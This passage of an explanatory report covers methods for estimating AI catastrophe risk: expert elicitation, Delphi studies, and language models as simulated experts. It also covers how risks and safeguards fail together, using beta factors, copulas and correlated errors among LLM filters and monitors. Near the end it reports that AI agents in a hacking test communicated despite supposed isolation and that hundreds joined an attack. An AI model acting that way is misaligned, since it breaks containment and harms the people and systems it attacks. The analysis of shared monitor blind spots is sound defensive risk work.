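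The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. A tester short of time should therefore start with the quantities. Some experts also made simple mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without looking at the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

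Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They offer the numbers as a starting point for criticism, which seems right, since an outsider can at least see which parameter to dispute.

### Three false estimates

A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether these reviews catch mistakes, SaferAI altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent all twelve to one of its reviewers. It raised the attackers' chance of running their code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85% and of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and cut their chance of collecting valuable data from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three changes. He suggested about 60% for running the code, thought the figure for administrator rights was a little high, and did not expect data collection to hinder attackers.

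One reviewer's success is very weak evidence. SaferAI had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, so he was looking for them. Murray and colleagues do not report what he thought of the nine genuine estimates, and a reviewer who objected to everything would also have caught all three false ones. Even if he accepted the other nine, a reviewer who catches only 37% of errors has a 5% chance of catching all three.

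The errors in the false values were also fairly large. If twelve estimates were each just 10% too high, a reviewer might accept every one of them, but their product would be about three times the correct value. A better version of the check would use several reviewers, include small errors as well as large ones, and count how often the reviewers object to genuine figures.

### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI's experts followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then answer again. Each expert first studies the material alone and gives private estimates with reasons, so the most senior person cannot set the figure for everyone else. The group then discusses the points on which it disagrees most. In SaferAI's study, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting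 tournaments) led this discussion. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates. Experts do not have to agree with the group or change their answers.

For each quantity, the experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess. Finally, they say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two extremes. Starting with the extremes makes people think of reasons for high and low values before they settle on a best guess. Letting experts choose the confidence level helps because people asked for a 90% range usually make it too narrow.

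The analyst then has to make the ranges comparable, often by stretching them in proportion to the confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 2%, with a range of 1% to 6% and 60% confidence. To convert this to a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 0.5% to 8%. SaferAI instead fits a curve to each expert's answers, then gives all the experts equal weight, regardless of their past accuracy.

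### Cooke's performance weighting

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method for weighting experts' judgements by how well they answer "seed" questions. The experts answer these along with the questions of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions but the experts do not. For example, a seed question might ask how many ransomware claims a certain insurer received last quarter. For each one, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth falls into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

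For N seed questions, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the expected share of truths in bin i and sᵢ is the actual share. The larger the result, the worse the match. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which for four bins comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are three invented experts with 20 seed questions each.

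| Expert | Truths in each bin, from lowest to highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 |

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score that rewards narrow ones. Analysts often give no weight to experts who score below a cut-off. If these three experts are equally informative, A gets about nine times B's weight. C gets almost none, because 12 of the 20 true values fell outside C's 90% ranges. Overconfidence on that scale is common among specialists.

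A good score on seed questions may not carry over to an unprecedented catastrophe. An expert who knows last quarter's ransomware claims understands today's criminal market, but the catastrophe may involve attackers and AI models that don't exist yet. Forecasters also improve by finding out when they were wrong, and nobody has had such feedback on AI catastrophes. Twenty questions can show whether an expert's 5% tails are about right, but not whether "one in 1,000" should have been "one in 100". By the rule of three, it would take about 300 comparable forecasts without an event to rule out a rate of one in 100.

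A bad score is more useful than a good one, because if an expert's ranges repeatedly miss the correct answers to ordinary factual questions, the analyst has reason to distrust that expert's ranges for catastrophes too.

SaferAI had no seed questions, so it checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some were evidently more confident than their disagreement with the others justified. But Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group may be far from the truth, in which case an expert deserves no credit for being close to the average.

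### The MIT-led Delphi study

SaferAI's experts estimated small parts of a scenario. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe directly. Their MIT-led Delphi study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It involved 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective measures.

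| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe without new safeguards (95% interval) | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean probability of at least 10%. Even with new safeguards, every risk stayed above 5%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs, which depends on how strongly the risks are correlated.

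The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, and they would be just as narrow if the whole profession were wrong. A tester has to convert the figures before comparing them with an annual rate. If the yearly risk is constant, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year.

The study defines a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, a million deaths correspond to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two experts could therefore both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, with one thinking of a pandemic and the other of several years of heavy losses from cybercrime. The study also includes gradual harms such as rising inequality, so a catastrophe need not be a single incident,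 whereas under California's SB 53 it must be. The severity scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin at $100 billion, so no category fits the estimate of an expert who expects $50 billion.

A mean also doesn't show whether raters are split. If eight of ten raters say 5% and two say 85%, the mean is 21%, about four times the estimate most of them gave. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so a tester can compare the means with the medians.

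The participants were specialists without a forecasting record. Some had volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for far larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. The definitions of catastrophe differ too much for this comparison to show which group is right. A developer shouldn't copy 21% into its register, but if its own figure for a similar harm is 0.1%, it should be able to explain why it disagrees with most of this panel.

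### AI and biological risk

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. Participants then estimated the chance if AI models reached particular levels of ability. If a model could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, the median expert estimate rose to 1.5%. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell back to 0.4%.

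The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Nobody can check either figure against history, because supporting a rate of 0.3% would take about 1,000 years without such an epidemic.

The experts' forecasts of AI ability were poor. Most expected that no model would match the virologists before 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The future danger the experts described depended on a model reaching this level, which happened before the study came out.

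The study was still useful at that point because it had asked conditional questions. If the institute had asked only for the risk in 2026, the mistake about timing would have affected every answer. Instead, a reader could correct the timing and keep the 1.5%. It is less clear how much trust that figure still deserves. An expert who learns that a model has passed the test five years early may decide that the world is more dangerous, or that the test was a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon. A developer relying on such a mapping should consult the experts again once a model meets the condition.

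### Order-of-magnitude bands

The broad likelihood bands of Wisakanto and colleagues span orders of magnitude, and assessors combine them with severity levels that run from marginal to globally catastrophic. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Assessors can agree on a band far more quickly than on a number. Three people who think a probability is 2%, 4% and 7% would all place it in a band that runs from 1% to 10%. Bands are precise enough for sorting hundreds of hazards into those that need work and those that don't.

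Bands are awkward when a developer has to multiply them or compare the result with a limit. If each of the three factors is between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000. Bands can also hide changes. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the biological study crosses the line at 1%, but another fivefold rise, from 0.15% to 0.75%, would stay inside one band and leave the assessor's table unchanged. The developer whose model can write attack code needs a narrower range than that, because a fivefold error reverses its decision. A sensible compromise is to use bands for the first sorting and ask for numbers, with ranges, where a risk is close to the limit.

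### Language models as estimators

Few experts understand both AI and either biology or hacking, and SaferAI's procedure can take up to a month of their part-time work for a single scenario, so SaferAI also tried simulating experts. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five professionals, such as the head of a team that tests companies' systems by attacking them, and collected estimates from each.

On the ransomware scenario, for which SaferAI also had human estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the people did, and sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI. Most worryingly for work on catastrophes,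 the human estimates developed heavier tails as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the model's showed no such pattern.

The comparison shows how closely a language model imitates nine people, but nobody knows how accurate those people are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants found it promising that simulated experts' estimates correlate highly with people's estimates or with known answers, though they also noted work in which the models were unreliable in some respects. Highly correlated estimates can still be very biased. For example, estimates that are always 70% too low correlate perfectly with the truth. Language models have made reasonable forecasts of real events, but the forecasting questions resolve within months, so they have the same problem as Cooke's seed questions.

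Five simulated experts played by one model are also likely to share mistakes, like underwriters with the same training. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the estimator and the model whose Cybench score defined the current level of AI. Nothing suggests that this skewed the results, but a developer that used its own model to estimate that model's danger would have a conflict of interest. The workshop recommended using simulated experts within the same kind of structured process as human ones. They suit repetitive work, such as re-estimating a parameter under 200 assumptions to find which ones matter. A developer shouldn't rely on them to estimate the size of the worst losses.

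### Challenging the estimates

A tester can do much to stress test an expert estimate without new data. The hypothetical developer with the assumption register estimates 0.02 serious misuse events a year, each costing $100 million. The expected annual loss is therefore $2 million, which is below the developer's limit of $10 million.

The tester can ask for the same quantity in two ways. An expert might give an attack a 20% chance of success and then, asked about its ten steps separately, give each a 75% chance, which implies only a 5.6% chance that all ten succeed. Either the expert had other routes to success in mind or one of the answers is wrong, and the tester should find out which before using either. The format of the answer also affects the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that members of the public give far lower probabilities of human extinction when they answer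 in the form "1 in X" than as a percentage.

Widening the ranges is often more damaging. The register lists a range of 0.002 to 0.2 for the rate. If the developer is right to be 90% confident in that range, and its beliefs follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.02, the mean rate is about 0.053 and the expected loss is $5.3 million. If it should be only 70% confident, the median stays at 0.02, but the mean rate rises to about 0.24, which is above the top of the range, and the expected loss rises to about $24 million.

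The tester should also recalculate the estimate with each expert left out in turn. Suppose the three specialists behind the rate gave 0.005, 0.02 and 0.2. Their average implies an expected loss of $7.5 million. Leaving out the most pessimistic specialist lowers this to $1.25 million, while leaving out either of the others raises it to over $10 million. The decision then depends on whether one person is right, so the tester needs to hear that person's reasons. The same check would be useful for SaferAI's ransomware results. The mean of the human experts' distribution was above the middle half of the draws, so a minority of high values was pulling it up, and these may have come from one or two of the nine experts.

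Replacing the severity distribution can change the result by as much. Suppose an expert says that an attack would cost between $30 million and $1 billion, most likely $60 million. SaferAI's PERT distribution treats the range as firm limits and gives a mean of about $212 million. A Pareto curve that starts at $30 million and leaves 5% of losses above $1 billion fits the expert's words about as well, but its tail index is 0.85, so its mean is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum loss. A maximum of $100 billion gives a mean of about $400 million, and a maximum of $1 trillion gives about $630 million. At 0.02 events a year, the expected annual loss is $4.2 million with the PERT distribution and $12.5 million with the Pareto curve and the higher maximum. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably understates risks with heavy tails and recommend modelling the tails separately.

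Finally, the tester should check whether the benchmark behind a mapping is saturated, meaning that the best models already solve nearly all of it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% the following year. Once a model solves every task, the mapping gives the same risk estimate for that model and any stronger successor. A model like GPT-6 Cyber, which helped write working exploits for hundreds of Linux flaws, is probably more capable than anything the experts considered when they looked at Cybench puzzles. The mapped value is then at best a lower bound, and the developer needs a harder benchmark and a new round of estimates.

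### The dispute over false precision

Many people object that an analyst who multiplies ten guesses and reports $7.5 million has made guesswork look like measurement, and that a manager who sees the figure on a slide will treat it as one. The MIT-led study shows how easily this happens. Saeri and colleagues explain in the paper that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below 10%. But the first finding on the study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

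Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a developer who writes "low" has made the same guess but hidden it. In the 1950s Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, asked colleagues what probability they had meant when they jointly wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Murray and colleagues add that nobody can disprove a prediction of "significantly" more damage. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly totals don't change, the modellers have to explain why.

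The reply is convincing for the parts of an estimate but much less so for the total. SaferAI expects, for example, that each ransomware gang will attack noticeably more often once AI models solve all of BountyBench. Security companies could see whether that happens, although they might struggle to tell how much of the increase was due to AI. Nobody can check a rate of one catastrophe in 1,000 years this way, whether the developer writes it as a number or as "very low", but a tester can at least multiply the number by five and see whether the decision changes. To avoid claiming more than it knows, the developer in the example should report an expected loss of "roughly $1 million to $25 million, depending mainly on one specialist's view of the rate and on how far we trust our ranges", and leave the $7.5 million figure in the working papers.

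## Testing whether risks and safeguards fail together

To estimate how likely a catastrophe is, or how likely two are in the same year, a developer needs to know how the scenarios are connected as well as how frequent and severe each one is. Similarly, the rate at which two safeguards both fail equals the product of their individual failure rates only if they fail independently.

### Four kinds of link

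Several harms can share a cause. A new jailbreak, for instance, can help criminals attack hospitals, banks and water companies in the same month, and a developer that fixes it reduces all three risks.

One harm can also trigger another, as when an attack on a power grid stops a city's water pumps. If the attack has a 1% chance per year and stops the pumps in 30% of cases, it adds about 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a water failure. A developer that estimated that chance from records of ordinary breakdowns has left out this added risk.

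Harms with separate origins can make each other worse. Losing a region's hospitals for three days kills more people during a pandemic than in a quiet month, so adding the two separate death tolls underestimates the total. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a similar loop in financial markets. AI traders act on similar signals, their predictions move the prices they are predicting, and people gradually lose the skill to judge for themselves. The loop multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − r), as if each dollar lost caused another r dollars of losses, which caused r² more, and so on. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. If r were 0.7, those losses would more than triple. Their range depends heavily on their model, and they accept that they have not isolated the feedback from prices as a cause.

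Finally, safeguards can share a weakness. For example, a filter and a monitor that are both language models may misread the same disguised request. More attackers then succeed than if the safeguards failed independently, even though the number of attackers stays the same.

Different links need different remedies, so a tester should record which link is present before quantifying it. Backup power for the pumps would break the link between the grid and the water supply, but it would do nothing about the jailbreak.

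### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers had to deal with shared weaknesses early because reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had little data on how often duplicates failed together, so it calculated two extremes. Two pumps that each fail 1% of the time would both fail 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent, and 1% of the time if they always failed together. The study used the geometric mean of the two extremes, which is 0.1% in this example.

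In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back each other up. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks had set fire to the material sealing the gap where cables passed through a wall. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, including those for the cooling systems, which ran through the same space. The operators improvised another way to cool the reactor.

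At about the same time, the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simpler model. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its duplicate. If each of two safeguards fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]².

If q is 1% and β is 10%, shared causes contribute 0.1% and coincidence contributes 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent safeguards.

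In this model, a third safeguard may add little protection. If all three safeguards failed independently, adding the third would cut the joint failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million. If the third is exposed to the same shared causes as the first two, the rate falls only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Halving β for the original two instead would lower it to 0.059%. A developer with two overlapping filters may therefore gain more from making them less alike than from adding a third.

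Fleming's model assumes that a shared cause disables every duplicate, so later models added parameters for causes that disable only some duplicates, such as two pumps out of four. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission built a database of common-cause failures from operators' reports. Analysts without suitable data often used 10% as a starting value for β, but that is a rule of thumb for pumps and valves, not for AI safeguards.

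Even a β estimated from good records covers only the causes that appear in those records. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the external power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which its owner had prepared for waves of about six metres. Only one generator kept supplying power, and three reactors melted down. Some of the other generators stood above the water and had a different cooling system, but they could not supply power because the flood had reached their switchboards in the basement.

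Records of worn parts and faulty maintenance did not include such a flood, so analysts had to model it separately. Most risk assessments had also considered one reactor at a time, but the flood struck the whole site. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by buying its filter and its monitoring from different companies without noticing that both rely on the same cloud provider and would fail if it did.

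### Three risks at 1% a year

Dependence between catastrophes can make some outcomes more likely and others less likely. Take three risks, each with a 1% chance per year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. Now suppose a shared cause with a 0.5% chance per year triggers all three, and each risk also has enough independent causes of its own to keep its total at 1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 1.99%, but the chance of all three in the same year rises from 0.0001% to about 0.5%.

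| Catastrophes in a year | Independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 2.97% | 1.99% |
| Two or more | 0.03% | 0.51% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

The shared cause lowers the chance of any catastrophe by a third and makes multiple catastrophes in the same year 17 times as likely. Over 10,000 years, each risk occurs about 100 times in both cases, for a total of about 300 catastrophes. When the risks are independent, these are spread over about 297 years, with hardly any overlap. With the shared cause, 150 of them fall in just 50 years and the other 150 in about 149 more, so only about 199 years contain a catastrophe, but many more of those years contain several.

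The adverse assumption for a stress test depends on what the developer wants to avoid. If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, assuming independence is more cautious. If the developer or the public could recover from one catastrophe but not from three, the tester should assume a shared cause.

If an analyst knows only the probability of each event, the chance of at least one event lies between the largest probability and the sum of them all, capped at 100%. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each, roughly the lowest figure consistent with the MIT-led Delphi study's headline finding, give a range from 10% to 100%. The chance is 10% if all 18 always occur together, and 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they are independent. It can reach 100% only if the catastrophes are spread out enough that every period has at least one. The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in every case, so the analyst needs information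 about dependence to narrow the range.

### Bayesian networks

An analyst can supply that information by drawing a Bayesian network, in which each node is an event or condition and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. The analyst gives each node a table of probabilities, one for every combination of the conditions that point to it. A fault tree can also include a shared cause, but a network makes it easier to represent causes that raise the chance of failure without guaranteeing it.

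In a hypothetical example, the developer with the assumption register could draw a node for "a new jailbreak technique is circulating", with arrows to "the filter misses a request" and "monitoring misses the request".

| | Probability of this condition | Filter misses | Monitoring misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new technique | 95% | 0.5% | 8% |
| New technique circulating | 5% | 10.5% | 48% |

Averaged over both conditions, the filter misses 1% of requests and monitoring misses 10%, which matches the register. If the two were independent, 1 request in 1,000 would get past both. Under the network, the figure is 0.95 × 0.005 × 0.08 plus 0.05 × 0.105 × 0.48, or 2.9 in 1,000. Monitoring therefore misses 29% of the requests that get past the filter, well over the 20% at which the developer said it would drop its claim of independence.

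If a request gets past the filter, the probability that a new technique is circulating rises from 5% to about 53%. A developer that sees its filter fail should therefore immediately trust its monitoring less.

Touzet and colleagues favour these networks because outsiders can inspect the assumptions, but they warn that the arrows are a strong assumption and hard to validate. If someone forgets to include the shared jailbreak, the network produces the same result as assuming independence, yet looks just as rigorous. The probability tables also grow quickly. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and somebody would have to guess most of them.

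### Copulas and the tail

A copula describes how several quantities move together, but not what causes what. The analyst converts each year's loss from each risk into a rank between 0 and 1, where a rank of 0.99 means a worse loss than in 99% of years. The copula is the joint distribution of these ranks. The analyst can therefore keep one loss curve for cyberattacks and another for pandemics, and choose the connection between them separately.

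The Gaussian copula takes its connection from two bell-shaped variables, X and Y, with correlation ρ. When X has the value x, Y has an average of ρx and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). To be as extreme as X, Y has to exceed its average by

x√[(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]

standard deviations. This distance grows with x, so the worse the first loss is, the less likely the second is to match it. As x increases without limit, the chance falls to zero for any correlation below 1. The Gaussian copula therefore has no tail dependence, even when ordinary losses are strongly correlated.

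A t copula starts with the same two variables but divides both by the same random number. When that number is very small, both variables become extreme together, as two risks might in a year with a shared shock. With 4 degrees of freedom, the setting that controls how often this happens, tail dependence is

2 × T₅(−√[5(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]),

where T₅ is the cumulative probability of a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. For a correlation of 0.5, this is 2 × T₅(−1.29), or about 0.25.

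The table shows the chance that a second risk is having an equally bad year, given how bad the year is for the first. Both copulas have a correlation of 0.5.

| First risk's year | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the worst 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Among the worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Among the worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| In the limit | 0% | 0% | 25% |

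The two copulas differ most for extreme events, where there is no data, and are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. In a century of records, an analyst would expect about 1.2 years in which both risks had one of their worst 5% of years under the Gaussian copula, and 1.7 under the t copula, so one or two such years would fit either. There are no joint losses from AI catastrophes, so nobody can calibrate the correlation or the degrees of freedom. A tester can still run both copulas and report how much the results differ. With two risks at 1% a year, the chance of both in the same year is 0.13% under the Gaussian copula and 0.29% under the t copula. For the 18 risks at 10%, a Gaussian copula with every correlation set to 0.5 gives about a 50% chance of at least one, compared with 85% if the risks are independent.

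Analysts also underestimate dependence by putting the wrong correlation into a Gaussian copula. They record each risk as 1 in years when it occurs and 0 otherwise, then use the correlation between these records instead of the underlying correlation. If two risks each have a 1% chance of occurring in a year and an underlying correlation of 0.5, their records correlate at only about 0.12. Putting 0.12 into the copula makes the joint probability about six times too low.

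### Safeguards that miss the same things

Nobody has observed joint catastrophes, but a developer can test whether its safeguards fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran such a test on checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Some of the checks were language models acting as judges, and one was a fixed set of rules that searched each action's text for known patterns. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

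Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their failures were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. When one failed, the other failed about half the time. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and a judge, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. In the beta-factor model, the overlap between the two judges corresponds to a β of about 46%. At that β, two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would fail together 0.46% of the time.

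Yang also found that improving one check may not improve the combination. Additional rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. A developer that reports only a separate score for each safeguard could not tell from those scores that the combination had not improved.

The rules and the judges failed almost independently in Yang's test, but nobody was trying to defeat them, and a determined attacker might make them fail together more often. Their failures were already less independent on an unfamiliar set of actions, where the rules missed more than half. Yang could not establish how much of the overlap among the judges' failures came from actions that are hard for any check to recognise, with estimates from 32% to 62%. Replacing one judge with another will not help with those actions.

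The developer with the register could easily run the same kind of test by sending the 20 red-team requests that got past its filter to the monitoring system. If monitoring misses two, the estimated miss rate is 10%, which matches the register, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32% and includes the 20% that would refute the claim. If monitoring misses ten out of 100, the interval is about 5% to 18%, which excludes 20% and supports the claim. The red team would need about 10,000 attempts to collect 100 requests that get past a filter that blocks 99% of them.

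### Correlated errors across language models

Yang's result fits a broader pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports, across 130 models, that mistakes become more similar as ability increases.

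The pattern holds for newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A simple formula converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

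n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The three judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Hossain and colleagues also made ten judges from five smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download) by prompting each one in two styles. The correlation among these ten was lower, at 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

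Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at only 0.07 between the leading models and the open-weight ones. A developer might therefore get a more independent check from a weaker model of a different kind than from a rival's best model. However, a mixed panel of 11 was right slightly less often by majority vote than the three leading models alone.

The number of suppliers is thus a poor measure of diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues. The correlation between two models can also vary greatly with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, with 0.74 for Claude and Gemini alone. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12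 between Claude and Gemini on 62 other tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90.

Spiro's figure probably overstates how alike the models are. A forecast's error is the difference between the prediction and what happened, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. The result still gives developers reason for caution when they ask several language models to estimate a risk, since the models' agreement may add little evidence. Together, the studies suggest that testers should measure correlation on the task the safeguard performs, because a low correlation on general questions may not hold for dangerous requests.

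### When every model fails

A developer with three or more safeguards needs to know how often all of them fail together, which can't be calculated from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose that three safeguards each fail in 100 of 1,000 attacks, and that each pair fails together in 20. All three fail together 20 times if those 20 attacks are the same for every pair, but never if the three sets of 20 don't overlap. The individual failure rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

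Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the full joint failure rate for 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 open-ended maths problems, every model was wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to all the pairs of models predicted 2.3%, and a Clayton copula, which does have tail dependence, predicted only 2.6%. The prediction was accurate for two models but fell further below the measured rate as Chen added more. Chen attributes this to a few problems that every model gets wrong. These barely affect the correlation between two models, but they set a minimum for the joint failure rate that no additional model can lower. Choosing a t copula over a Gaussian one would therefore not necessarily fix the error, and a tester may do better to add an explicit shared cause, as in the beta-factor model.

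The evidence is thin, since 17 problems give a 95% interval of 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also have had a wrong answer in the key, which would make every model appear to fail. Chen found a similar pattern in programming, where all 18 models tested failed the same five of 63 problems. However, there were no multiple-choice science questions that all the models failed. When Chen removed the answer choices from the same type of question, every model failed the same 10 of 79. On a multiple-choice test, one model out of many can guess the right answer by luck, so a developer that tests its safeguards in that format may underestimate how often they all fail.

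### Agents and contractors in 2026

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face provides more direct evidence about AI agents. METR reported the following month that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a test of hacking ability, although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A risk model in which each agent independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of joining would have predicted that about one would join.

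The agents' communication is stronger evidence of dependence than the number who joined, because one agent's discovery could influence the rest. The number alone doesn't prove dependence, since the agents faced the same test and each might have attacked without hearing from the others. Either way, the 1,200 agents were not 1,200 separate chances for good behaviour. Any estimate that relied on their isolation also applied the same assumption to all of them, and that assumption failed for a large group. A tester can therefore ask what would happen if every copy of an agent took the same harmful action in the same hour, and which safeguards would still work.

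Developers can also depend on the same supplier. Several had incidents in 2026 that involved the same testing contractor. The contractor may not have caused them, since a contractor with many clients will appear in more incidents by chance. But if a shared contractor makes an error, several developers may receive the same false reassurance or have the same accident. A regulator that counts their test results as separate confirmations would be too confident. Each developer's register should name the outside companies behind its evidence, so that anyone comparing the registers can find shared suppliers.

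### Reliance on a few foundation models

Customers also share suppliers. Many companies build their products on the same foundation model, a general-purpose AI model, so a fault in that model can reach all of them. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that the clearest new problem for insurers was that so many customers depend on a few foundation models. An insurer usually reduces its risk by taking on more clients, but this doesn't work if all the clients use the same faulty model. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, which may differ from the contracts, and they based their argument about shared dependence on reasoning about the market rather than on insurance claims.

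Guy Carpenter (2024), a reinsurance broker, had similarly described an AI vendor as a single point of failure for its customers if an attacker compromises its model or the service goes down. In 2025, however, the broker's analysts argued that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that matters for insurers' catastrophe models. According to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, they thought too few companies depended on AI, and for too little of their revenue, for an outage to cause catastrophic losses. Two leading firms that model cyber catastrophes agreed. The analysts expected AI to make ordinary attacks more frequent and severe, although one conceded that an attacker who goes from 10 attacks a week to 100 "could start to look like an aggregation".

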